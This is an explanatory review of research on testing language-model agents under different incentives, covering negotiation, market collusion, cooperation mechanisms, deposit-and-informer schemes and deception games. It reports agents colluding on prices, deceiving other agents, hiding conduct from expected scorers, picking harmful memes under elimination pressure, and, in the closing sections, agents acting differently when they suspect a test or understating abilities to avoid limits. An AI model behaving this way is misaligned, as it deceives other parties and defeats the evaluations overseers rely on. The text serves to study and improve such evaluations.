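Researchers can also vary incentives by giving agents different characters. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. Each deal settles five issues, and 720 deals are possible. Each agent has a secret score of up to 100 for every deal and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five agents, including the project's proposer and funder, which about 55 of the 720 deals do.

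Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent's motive as a set of weights. The agent looks for the deal with the highest value of

own weight × own score + the sum of (weight × estimated score) over the other parties.

Suppose one deal gives an agent 90 and the five others 50 each, while a second gives the agent 60 and the others 65 each. If the agent gives every score a weight of 1, the first deal totals 340 and the second 385, so it prefers the second. If it gives its own score a weight of 10, the totals are 1,150 and 925, so it prefers the first. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, while a greedy agent gives it much more. A saboteur values a failed negotiation above any deal and, in one version, puts a negative weight on a chosen victim's score.

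When all six GPT-4 agents were compromising, 81 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal that at least five parties could accept, and 33 per cent in one that all six could accept. With a greedy proposer, these rates fell to 27 and 9 per cent. They were 57 and 30 per cent with one greedy agent among the parties that wanted to restrict the project, and 65 and 15 per cent with two greedy agents among its beneficiaries. With only 20 runs per condition, the 16-point gap between 81 and 65 per cent is little more than the standard error, so only the greedy proposer's effect stands out clearly. The proposer also makes the final offer, which gives its greed more influence.

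The models never received these weights. The prompts told compromising agents to accommodate others, greedy agents to maximize their own benefit, and saboteurs to isolate a party by pushing for deals it would oppose. The experiment therefore measures how well a group copes with a member told to be difficult. This is useful because some users will give such instructions, but it does not show whether an agent would become difficult without being told to if its payoffs rewarded it.

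Some later work changes the task along with the payoffs. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defined cooperative, competitive and neutral conditions by the payoffs of two agents and compared the language in 5,760 dialogues. But the cooperative prompt described solving a puzzle, the competitive one a negotiation, and the neutral one a casual conversation. Vocabulary was most varied in the casual conversations, as one would expect of talk without a set subject, whatever the payoffs. A fairer comparison would have given two agents the same puzzle in both conditions, with a joint prize in one and a prize for the faster solver in the other.

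### The threat of removal

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) told agents what would happen to them instead of how to behave. In each round, an agent reads about a real event that spread online, chooses a meme about it and picks a community in which to post it. The agent's reward is karma, a count of upvotes and downvotes. One condition puts little pressure on the agent, while the other requires it to reach a financial target to stay in the market. No prompt tells the agent to post anything harmful, and all of them warn that moderators may remove harmful memes.

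All ten models chose harmful memes more often under the survival rule, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. If the rule had no effect, all ten would move in the same direction in about one in 500 experiments. The figures for individual models are less certain. Gemini 3 Flash's harmful choices rose from 26.09 to 44.83 per cent. These percentages look like 6 out of 23 decisions and 13 out of 29, so the two groups were probably small and not perfectly matched.

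Sakib and colleagues identify the elimination rule as the main cause, ahead of the reward and the threatening language. But three models chose harmful memes even more often, by 9.1 points on average, when they advised a client instead of investing for themselves. The models evidently didn't need a stake of their own to prefer memes they expected to earn more. They may simply have been following the goal in the prompt, regardless of who stood to benefit.

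This matched comparison involved one agent at a time, so it provides no evidence about how agents affect one another. It does show that varying incentives can be useful even without co-players.

### Poker, code and chat

The most ambitious attempt to vary a whole group's incentives is Game of Agents, an open-source testbed from *House Rules*, a paper presented at ICML 2026. It combines a poker tournament that rates the players' skill, a marketplace for code, and a public chat channel. Experimenters can keep the task fixed while changing the scoring, the reviews, how buyers and sellers settle a sale, whether agents can see which model the others run on, and the mix of agents. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a related system, Diagon, in *When Agent Markets Arrive*. It is a programmable market where agents delegate work to one another.

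The abstract of *House Rules* gives results from 39 runs and some additional matched controls. When the buyer's payment went to the seller, agents given a cooperative prompt made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours. The average rose to 32.0 with the same prompt when the only change was in how sales were settled, so that the seller still earned the price but the buyer paid nothing.

More purchases may not mean better cooperation. Suppose two agents buy worthless code from each other at a price of 10. If buyers pay, each agent spends 10 and earns 10, so neither gains. If purchases are free to the buyer but the seller still earns the price, each ends up 10 ahead. The new rule rewards fake trade as much as useful trade, and counting purchases does not distinguish them. To find out whether the agents were helping each other, the experimenters would have to check whether buyers used the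 code and whether it improved their play.

Removing public reviews, again with the same cooperative prompt, had the opposite effect, cutting purchases from 12.2 to 2.5. Both differences are large, but the abstract doesn't report the number of runs per condition or how much the runs varied, so it is unclear how precise the measurements are.

*House Rules* attributes "extreme laddering" to a rule that scored agents by their place in the tournament. This result is harder to interpret because the abstract does not define laddering. Laddering occurred in 19 of 291 agent-runs (one agent's participation in one run), compared with about 0.76 expected by chance. The chance figure comes from shuffling outcomes within each game, which suggests that laddering is some rare pattern in an agent's results.

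A count of 19 is far too high to be chance when the expected count is 0.76. But shuffling the outcomes also removes differences in skill between the agents, and a strong poker player will produce winning patterns that shuffled results lack under any scoring rule. To show that scoring by place caused the laddering, the experimenters would need to run the same agents under another scoring rule, and the abstract does not make clear whether the matched controls included such runs. The 19 cases may also be related, because agents in the same run play against each other.

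There is even less evidence about the effect of visible identities. When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, one agent proposed coordinating with another of the same model and received no reply. Such proposals can happen, but one message is not enough to estimate how often they do or to tell whether hiding identities would prevent them.

### Two models under two rules

A single average per model can hide the effect that a test of incentives is meant to find. Suppose an evaluator has teams of model M and teams of model N do the same job 20 times under each of two reward rules, and counts how often the team finishes on time.

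| | Own reward | Shared reward | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 28 of 40 |
| Model N | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 28 of 40 |

Both models finish 70 per cent of their runs. Sharing the reward raises M's rate by 20 percentage points and lowers N's by 10. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction:

(80 − 60) − (65 − 75) = 30 points.

The agents running on M may have started to help each other, while those running on N may have left the work to their teammates. Checking the logs could confirm this. If it is true, a company that rewards its agents as a team should choose M, and one that rewards them individually should choose N.

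Twenty runs per cell are not enough to establish that it is real. A success rate p over n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up. The standard error of the interaction is therefore

√((0.24 + 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.2275)/20) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 70, so the data are compatible with no interaction at all. With 80 runs per cell and the same success rates, it would run from 10 to 50. The difference between the two models' averages has a standard error of only 10 points in the original 20-run experiment. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference in averages thus takes four times as many runs.

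In Chen's experiment, when the rule eliminated the poorest agent, groups of Gemini 3 Pro lost 48 per cent of their members on average, and groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 19 per cent. When it eliminated the richest, the losses were 9 and 42 per cent. Averaged over the two rules, the models look almost equally safe, with losses of 28.5 and 30.5 per cent. But switching from the first rule to the second lowered Gemini's losses by 39 points and raised Claude's by 23, an interaction of 62 points. With more than 900 games for each combination of model and rule, Chen could measure each model's response to within about 4 points. Gemini's written reasoning would not have revealed its large response, because it mentioned rank or exploitation about equally often under both rules, in 44 and 48 per cent of cases.

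These two models showed the most extreme responses of the seven, in opposite directions. Picking out such a pair after seeing the results is risky in a small experiment, because seven models and five rules allow 210 two-by-two comparisons, and about ten would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test even if all the models responded alike. Chen's intervals are narrow enough to remove this worry, but an evaluator with 20 runs per cell should name the comparison of interest before starting.

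Two models can also swap ranks when payoffs stay the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only how they traded. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and the software matches buyers with sellers. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept a standing offer, post their own or pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade in the call market and 35.2 per cent in the auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8 per cent in the call market and 81.4 per cent in the auction.

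Each cell contains only ten markets, but this interaction of 82 points is too large to be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 25 points even if the results varied as widely as these averages allow. The cause is less certain, because a sealed bid takes one decision about price, while an auction also requires an agent to judge whether to accept an offer or wait for a better one. Gemini may have done badly because it lacked that skill, even though each trade was worth as much to it as before. Changing only the payoffs avoids this ambiguity because the agents face the same choices under every rule.

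## Tests that change the rules around the payoffs

Chupilkin changed only how agents traded. Evaluators can also keep the job and the stated goal the same but change the consequences of a choice. For instance, they can vary whether two agents meet again or whether promises are binding. Such changes can make cooperation rational for a selfish agent that would otherwise cheat.

### One dilemma under six rules

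In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none.

Repetition helps here for the same reason it helped the two sellers keep their price up. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, and each agent stops cooperating for good once the other defects, an agent earns 10 points on average by cooperating throughout, compared with 7 by defecting from the start.

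In the reputation test, each agent meets a new partner every round. The partner looks up how the agent treated others and defects if it finds a defection. This deters defection only if partners check often enough. If they check with probability q and records never clear, a permanent defector earns 15 − 8q on average, so cooperating earns at least as much when q is at least 62.5 per cent. Punishing a cheat also puts a defection on the punisher's record, so later partners need to know whom it was aimed at to judge it fairly.

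A mediator is a program that publishes its plan in advance and plays for any agent that delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both agents, A and B, delegate and defects if only one does. If B delegates, A gets 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B does not delegate, A does as well by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for A.

Agents can also sign a contract that moves points between them. If a lone defector has to give its partner 2 points, it keeps 1 and the partner ends up with 2. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

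A deposit is a sum an agent hands over before it starts and loses if somebody proves it broke the rules. With a deposit of 3 points and a 50 per cent chance of proof, an agent that defects loses 1.5 points on average, more than the single point it gains.

An authority imposes a sanction after a violation by fining the agents it catches. *Institutional AI* gives the condition for deterrence as pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule, p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of the penalty. Defecting here gains 1 point, so if the authority catches one defection in four, the fine has to be at least 4 points.

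### Four mechanisms in CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on language models. They combined each mechanism with four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with the payoffs above.
- **Public goods.** Three agents can pay into a shared pool, as in Huynh and colleagues' game. Each ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
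- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Naming one less than the other agent always pays, so careful reasoning leads both down to 2.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the business decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A business that takes the full investment and keeps the returns gets 20, leaving the investor with nothing.

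Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In every prompt, they told the model to maximize its own points. They ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. In the repetition and reputation tests, agents saw the previous three rounds, and the chance of another round was 80 per cent. In the mediator and contract tests, each agent proposed a design, all of them voted, and the winning design applied.

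Tewolde and colleagues also proved that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the single game, such as mutual defection, then each mechanism has an equilibrium with those better payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the threats behind it remain rational to carry out after someone has cheated. For reputation, this result requires a full history that also covers partners' earlier partners. With a limited history, they proved only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, possibly one that rests on threats nobody would want to carry out.

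Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the theorem does not guarantee that agents will find the good equilibrium. The models' results differed widely. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
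| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Which mechanism scores higher depends on the game. On the same rescaled measure, contracts scored 0.88 in the public goods game and repetition 0.33, but in the trust game repetition scored 0.89 and contracts 0.78.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models gave little credit for good behaviour. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had just defected. Several models began the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma by defecting, which gave them a bad record from the start. Records helped more in Game of Agents, where removing public reviews sharply reduced purchases.

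For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who keep switching to models that earn more. The six models started with equal shares, and over 1,000 steps those with higher payoffs gained share, though the models themselves did not learn. Without a mechanism, this pressure eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it eliminated models that defected or played erratically, and cooperation became almost universal. That is encouraging for a market in which users choose among these six models, but none of them was built to exploit the others, and a new model that was might fare differently.

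### What a rank under one mechanism predicts

The table gives each model's average payoff in the equal mix, on the same scale. Contract payments can raise one agent's payoff above 1 while lowering another's.

| Model | Repetition | Mediator | Contract | Reputation, partner's record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
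| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The models' ranks under repetition have a correlation of 0.83 with their ranks under mediators, 0.83 with those under contracts, and −0.71 with those under reputation. With only six models, none of these correlations is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so a model's rank under repetition is at best a rough guide to its rank under mediators or contracts.

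The apparent reversal under reputation is even less reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' partners visible, Gemini without reasoning came last when agents saw three rounds of history, but first when they saw two or four. So a model's rank under one version of reputation doesn't predict its rank even under a slightly different version.

### A written ban and a ladder of fines

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could also support collusion. For example, two sellers can make their cartel more stable by signing a contract that requires anyone who undercuts to compensate the other. *Institutional AI* tests rules meant to prevent collusion, in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices (Cournot competition). Two firms sell the same two products, and the price of each product falls as their combined output of it rises. Each firm can make one product for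 $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival.

The study compared a market without rules, a market with a written ban, and a market with penalties. The ban told firms not to coordinate, divide the products between them or restrict output, and warned that someone might monitor them. It carried no penalty. The penalties followed a published "governance graph", which lists the possible states of a firm and the permitted moves between them:

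1. After each round, a program looks for firms changing output together, output that hardly varies between firms, high concentration and specialization in one product.
2. If it finds enough evidence, it moves the firm from active to warned, then to fined, and in the last resort to suspended.
3. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period.
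4. Firms that change course for long enough earn credits that reduce their fines, and can return to good standing.
5. Before every round, each firm gets a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

Each condition had 90 runs, with three batches of five runs for each of six model pairings. The study scored collusion from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe.

| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
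|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 45 (50%) | 40 (44.4%) | 5 (5.6%) |
| Average score, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

Severe collusion was 5.6 percentage points lower with the ban, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 20-point fall to a 9-point rise. The ban may have helped Grok and harmed GPT-5 Mini, although each pairing had only 15 runs per condition. Keppo and colleagues had found that GPT-5 Mini responded to an instruction not to collude, so a failed ban in one market doesn't mean bans never work.

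Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings. Of the 90 runs, 81 included at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the authority imposed 427 fines in total, so the threat alone was rarely enough. The notices also included instructions to diversify across products and reports on the firms' progress, so clearer instructions could explain part of the improvement. Sending the same notices without deducting any money would separate the two effects.

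### What the collusion score counted

The score measured how much each firm specialized in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium. Both are signs of a divided market, but firms can also specialize because they make one product more cheaply.

The severe category includes outcomes where customers pay less than under competition as well as outcomes where they pay more. At the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. In the earlier experiment that this study set out to replicate, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price is then $57.50 and each firm earns about $1,438, so customers pay less and the firms gain nothing. This counts as severe because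 the firms specialize 3.2 times as much as at the competitive equilibrium. If each firm instead made 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the result would also count as severe, but the price would rise to $70 and each firm would earn $1,800.

The fall from 50 to 5.6 per cent is therefore strong evidence that the penalties reduced market division, but not that they saved customers money. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent under the penalties, but the study attributes this partly to the fines. The program that imposed the fines checked for the same two patterns as the score, so firms paid directly for the behaviour the study counted. A separate measure, such as the price customers paid, would make a better test.

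### Deposits and rewards for informers

Fines require an authority that can detect collusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose paying the colluders to report each other. Their scheme is for embodied agents, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, whose collusion can look like a slipped grip or a sensor error. It has four steps:

1. Every agent pays a service deposit when it joins.
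2. An agent that wants to report collusion adds a reporting deposit and sends encrypted evidence to the system's manager.
3. If the report is valid, the informer gets its reporting deposit back and a reward, while the agents it named pay a penalty.
4. If the report is invalid, the informer loses the reporting deposit.

A program on a blockchain makes the payments without revealing who the informer is.

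Suppose two delivery robots can each gain 10 by colluding. A robot that is reported loses its deposit of 30, and an informer earns 15. If its partner stays silent, a robot gains 10 by staying silent and 15 by reporting. If its partner reports, a robot loses 30 by staying silent, but has a chance of being first if it reports. Reporting is better in both cases, so neither robot can rely on the other to stay silent.

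The colluders can respond by demanding collateral from each other, which an informer would lose. In this example, collateral of more than 5 makes silence the better choice for a robot that expects its partner to stay silent. Liu and colleagues rely on anonymity to prevent this kind of retaliation. That could work in a large group, but a robot with only one accomplice would know who had reported it.

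Liu and colleagues report that the scheme broke up colluding groups in simulation and in real-world trials, and that performance stayed close to that of a system without collusion. They assume that agents are rational and respond to payoffs, that agents collude or defame others only when they gain by it, and that the manager is honest. If experimenters program agents to collude for a payoff and to switch when another option has a higher payoff, betrayal shows that the incentives work as designed, but not that language models that began colluding on their own would betray each other for a reward. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better for outcomes they claimed to prefer, which is a reason to test this directly.

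### Changing procedures without changing payoffs

The mechanisms in CoopEval and the fines in the Cournot market change what an agent can expect to earn by cheating. Chupilkin's trading rules did not, but they still had a large effect. Averaged over four models, agents achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains in a call market, 71.5 per cent in a continuous double auction and 56.4 per cent when random pairs bargained. The bargaining pairs agreed on prices closest to the competitive range but missed many worthwhile trades, so an evaluator who checked only prices would have ranked the least efficient rule best.

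The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7 per cent when sellers posted fixed prices, but 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. The side that set the price was evidently too generous, even though the prompts gave each agent its own payoff to earn.

Some model rankings were more stable here than in CoopEval. GPT-5 came first or second under all five trading rules, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came first under two of them and last in the continuous double auction. Testing under several rules can therefore identify dependable models as well as unreliable ones.

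In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents government posts under three stylized systems of authority and used a language model to judge whether they abused their power. Depending on the system, at least one failure occurred in 30 to 87.5 per cent of runs with GPT-5 mini and in 10 to 80 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3.5-4B failed in every run under all three systems. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm the rules, but Qwen3.5-4B is small and the larger Claude did better, so Qwen's failures may have more to do with poor training or skill. Each combination of model and system had only about ten runs, but the results do show that a rule can work well on one model and fail on another.

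### False reports and concealment

A rule that rewards reports or punishes detected collusion also gives agents a reason to make false reports or hide what they do. Liu and colleagues list false accusations among the attacks their scheme must withstand. In the robot example, suppose the reporting deposit is 5 and the reward is 15. Lying is then profitable if the manager accepts more than one false report in four. Raising the deposit to 45 makes lying unprofitable unless the manager accepts more than three in four, but it also discourages an honest robot whose evidence is only 60 per cent likely to convince the manager. A robot could also propose collusion to collect the reward for reporting it. A test could measure how often agents lie for the reward by offering it to a group that isn't colluding and counting the accusations.

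There is already evidence that agents hide their behaviour when they expect someone to check it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to deceive the scorer they expected, and Claude Fable 5 turned down a price-fixing offer by email while privately planning to match its rival's prices.

The firms in the Cournot market could hide less because the program had access to every quantity they produced. They could still have stayed just below the limits, which *Institutional AI* names as a risk. Concentration runs from 0.5, when two firms share a product equally, to 1, when one firm makes all of it. A fined firm could get relief only at 0.65 or below. Under the penalties, concentration averaged about 0.63, as one would expect if firms were aiming for the limit, but individual runs varied too widely for the average to show whether they were. New runs with the limit at 0.60 and everything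 else unchanged would show whether the firms followed it.

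## Whether results under test incentives carry over to use

An evaluator can easily vary fines and contracts in a simulated market, but nobody loses real money there, and the agents may behave differently in a real business. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues against relying on such tests. She doubts that another round of the prisoner's dilemma will help and proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead.

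### Objections to games as tests

Tilli argues that simple games are easy to interpret but hard to generalize from. In more complex scenarios, it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. An evaluation that varies the incentives avoids part of this problem, because the model's reasoning ability is the same under every reward rule, even in a job as complex as running a vending machine business.

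A difference found in simulation may not appear in live play. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied information instead of rewards, giving some agents a description of how their opponent operated. In bargaining, the description slightly lowered the average score in simulation. In live games, the score was an estimated 2.5 percentile points higher with the description, but the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The live comparison was less precise because the platform could not replay the same opponent in the same state under both conditions, as a simulation can.

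Tilli also objects that models respond to framing and have probably seen the classic games in their training data. An evaluator can deal with framing by repeating the comparison in several wordings, as with payoff scale. To detect a memorized answer, the evaluator can change the payoffs until that answer is wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a bonus of 2 points for cooperating makes cooperating better whatever the other player does, so a model that still defects may be repeating a memorized answer.

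### Cooperation by accident

Tilli warns that an agent's cooperation could be falsely reassuring, because an agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate without having chosen to. She cites nothing later than September 2025, and newer results weaken her objection. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without written reasoning. Those models could have memorized that answer too, but memorization doesn't explain well why some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment began cooperating at a lower similarity when the benefit of cooperation rose.

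Recent models can also deceive. In the game *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows about a deadly room and the others don't. The informed agent deceived the others in every run with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, but in only 6 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94 per cent of all runs, and honesty made little difference unless the informed agent disclosed the danger. The number of deaths would therefore have been a poor measure of which models were honest.

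Incompetence can also look like hostility. In AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. The other agents voted with DeepSeek.

The objection is now weak for strong models in short games with clear payoffs. It still applies to long jobs like those in MAC-Bench, which agent teams rarely complete. Evaluators need checks like Yadav and colleagues' automated requests and replies to separate what agents will do in these jobs from what they can do.

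### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli would break cooperation down into the capabilities and propensities behind it. Researchers would study how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and separately measure how far a particular agent has it. She groups the properties into five clusters:

- motivation, such as altruism, spite and patience;
- modelling of itself and others, such as judging whom to trust;
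- communication and commitment, such as keeping a promise at a cost;
- normative behaviour, such as following norms and sanctioning those who break them;
- strategic intelligence, such as finding equilibria and resisting exploitation.

An evaluator can measure one property with many different tasks, so the result doesn't depend on any single story or game. In some cases the tasks may also be harder to recognize as tests.

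Patience is one example. For the two sellers who can charge 3 or 2.6, holding the high price pays if the chance p of another round is at least 0.75. If an agent values a reward in the next round at δ times the same reward now, the condition becomes pδ ≥ 0.75. The evaluator could estimate δ from choices unrelated to shops, such as 8 credits now or 10 next round. At p = 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.9 should hold the price (pδ = 0.81), while one with δ = 0.8 should undercut (pδ = 0.72). Running the market would then test the prediction, which is the role Tilli gives scenarios.

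*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that group outcomes are not enough. The study repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of people. The best-matching of nine models reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But on one of the networks, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for people. The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. A group can therefore behave as expected even when its members follow different rules from the ones the researchers had in mind.

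However, an agent's properties may not be stable enough to predict its behaviour. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five agents wrote private plans, announced what they would do and then acted, over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort, but broke 61.9 per cent of them in a game where someone has to give up some reward for the group, so a score for keeping promises in one game would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

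An agent that breaks its announcement does not always betray the others. When agents acted as diners splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke more than 96 per cent of their announcements, but the Llama agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

Tilli acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group but not another, and that badly defined properties could undermine the analysis. Her definition of trustworthiness includes keeping commitments even when the agent loses something by doing so, and a proper measurement must therefore vary how much it loses. Tests of properties therefore need varied incentives as well.

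### Deception among agents with a shared goal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied agents that did not have to announce anything (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, ICML 2026). *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) describes the experiment in full. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gather food, water and gold in four regions and can deposit supplies in a shared settlement, which uses one unit each of food and water per round and dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only its own region. In each of ten rounds, it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then acts.

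The agents' private goals differed between conditions. Aligned agents had to ensure the settlement's survival, while competitive agents had to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that had to visit every region. Each condition had 50 runs, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent taking part in one round) across the experiment.

| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
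|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of checkable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Settlements that survived | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Aligned groups had the highest rate of deception. If conflicting interests cause deception, they should have had the lowest rate and competitive groups the highest. Judging by the variation between runs, the true gap between aligned and competitive groups is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points. The gap between competitive and mixed groups is small enough to be due to chance.

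The definition of deception may explain part of this result. Fixed rules compared each message with what its sender had seen and counted any report about a region the sender had never visited as fabrication. If one agent sees gold in the mines and tells a second agent, the second agent's message counts as deceptive when it passes on the news, even though it is true. Agents trying to save a settlement have more reason to pass on news. But in the opening round, when no agent had yet received a message, the fabrication rate was already 15.3 per cent for aligned agents, compared with 8.3 per cent for competitive agents. The aligned agents' private plans rarely showed any intention to mislead, so many of these false reports may have been mistakes.

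The aligned agents were also not entirely free of competition. Every agent's instructions mentioned a ranking by gold if the settlement survived.

Competitive agents mostly talked less and kept more for themselves, using 9 per cent of their actions to deposit supplies, compared with 17 per cent for aligned agents. GPT-5.4 also judged whether the agents' private plans showed an intention to deceive. In 92.9 per cent of the competitive agent-rounds with planned deception, the agent sent no deceptive message, which Shi and colleagues call strategic silence. Many people would not regard keeping quiet in front of a rival as deception. A fuller theory of incentives would also predict this silence, because an agent gains little by informing its rivals or by lying to rivals who don't believe it. The results contradict the idea that more conflict means more lies, but they support the premise that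 agents act differently under different rewards. A task score based on the settlement's survival would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

The prompt may have encouraged the silence, since it had agents consider what was in their interest to "share or keep private" and include this in their plans. All groups had the same prompt, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between them. An appendix to Shi's thesis, a draft from April 2026, gives different deception rates for what appear to be the same runs: 32.44 per cent for aligned groups, 22.37 for mixed and 17.51 for competitive. The aligned groups still have the highest rate, but the order of the other two is reversed. The wide range of deception rates in *Four Bridges* is another reason not to assume that other models would behave like GPT-5.4.

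*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also reports false statements without an explicit incentive to deceive. In a sustainability game, agents' next actions contradicted 44 per cent of their declarations when they had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had permission. These figures do not separate lies from changes of mind.

### The test as an incentive

Tilli's remaining objection is that models may recognize a test and behave differently. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025), whom she cites, argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluators should plan for this. A score can affect whether a developer releases a model and what the developer allows it to do. If those consequences matter to the model, it has an incentive in addition to the one the evaluator varies.

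Suppose an agent gains g by colluding but loses L if it colludes in a test. If it believes it is in a test with probability q and expects no penalty otherwise, it will hold back when q ≥ g/L. Suppose also that L is 100 and the evaluator compares two reward rules, with g equal to 10 under the first and 20 under the second. The thresholds for q are then 0.1 and 0.2. An agent that puts the chance of a test at 0.5 holds back under both rules, so the evaluator sees no effect of the reward. If the same agent puts the chance at 0.15 in real use, it will collude under the second rule. The test result fails to carry over because the agent's beliefs differ between the two settings; if it suspected a test as strongly in real use, it would hold back there too.

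*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses a developer who tests an agent before deciding what to permit. The agent can understate its abilities in the test but cannot overstate them. In the paper's simplified model, if more capable agents also have aims closer to the developer's, the developer can do as well as if it knew each agent's abilities and aims. If more capable agents have aims further from the developer's, they have a reason to feign weakness to avoid tighter limits. The test then does not help the developer, who can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

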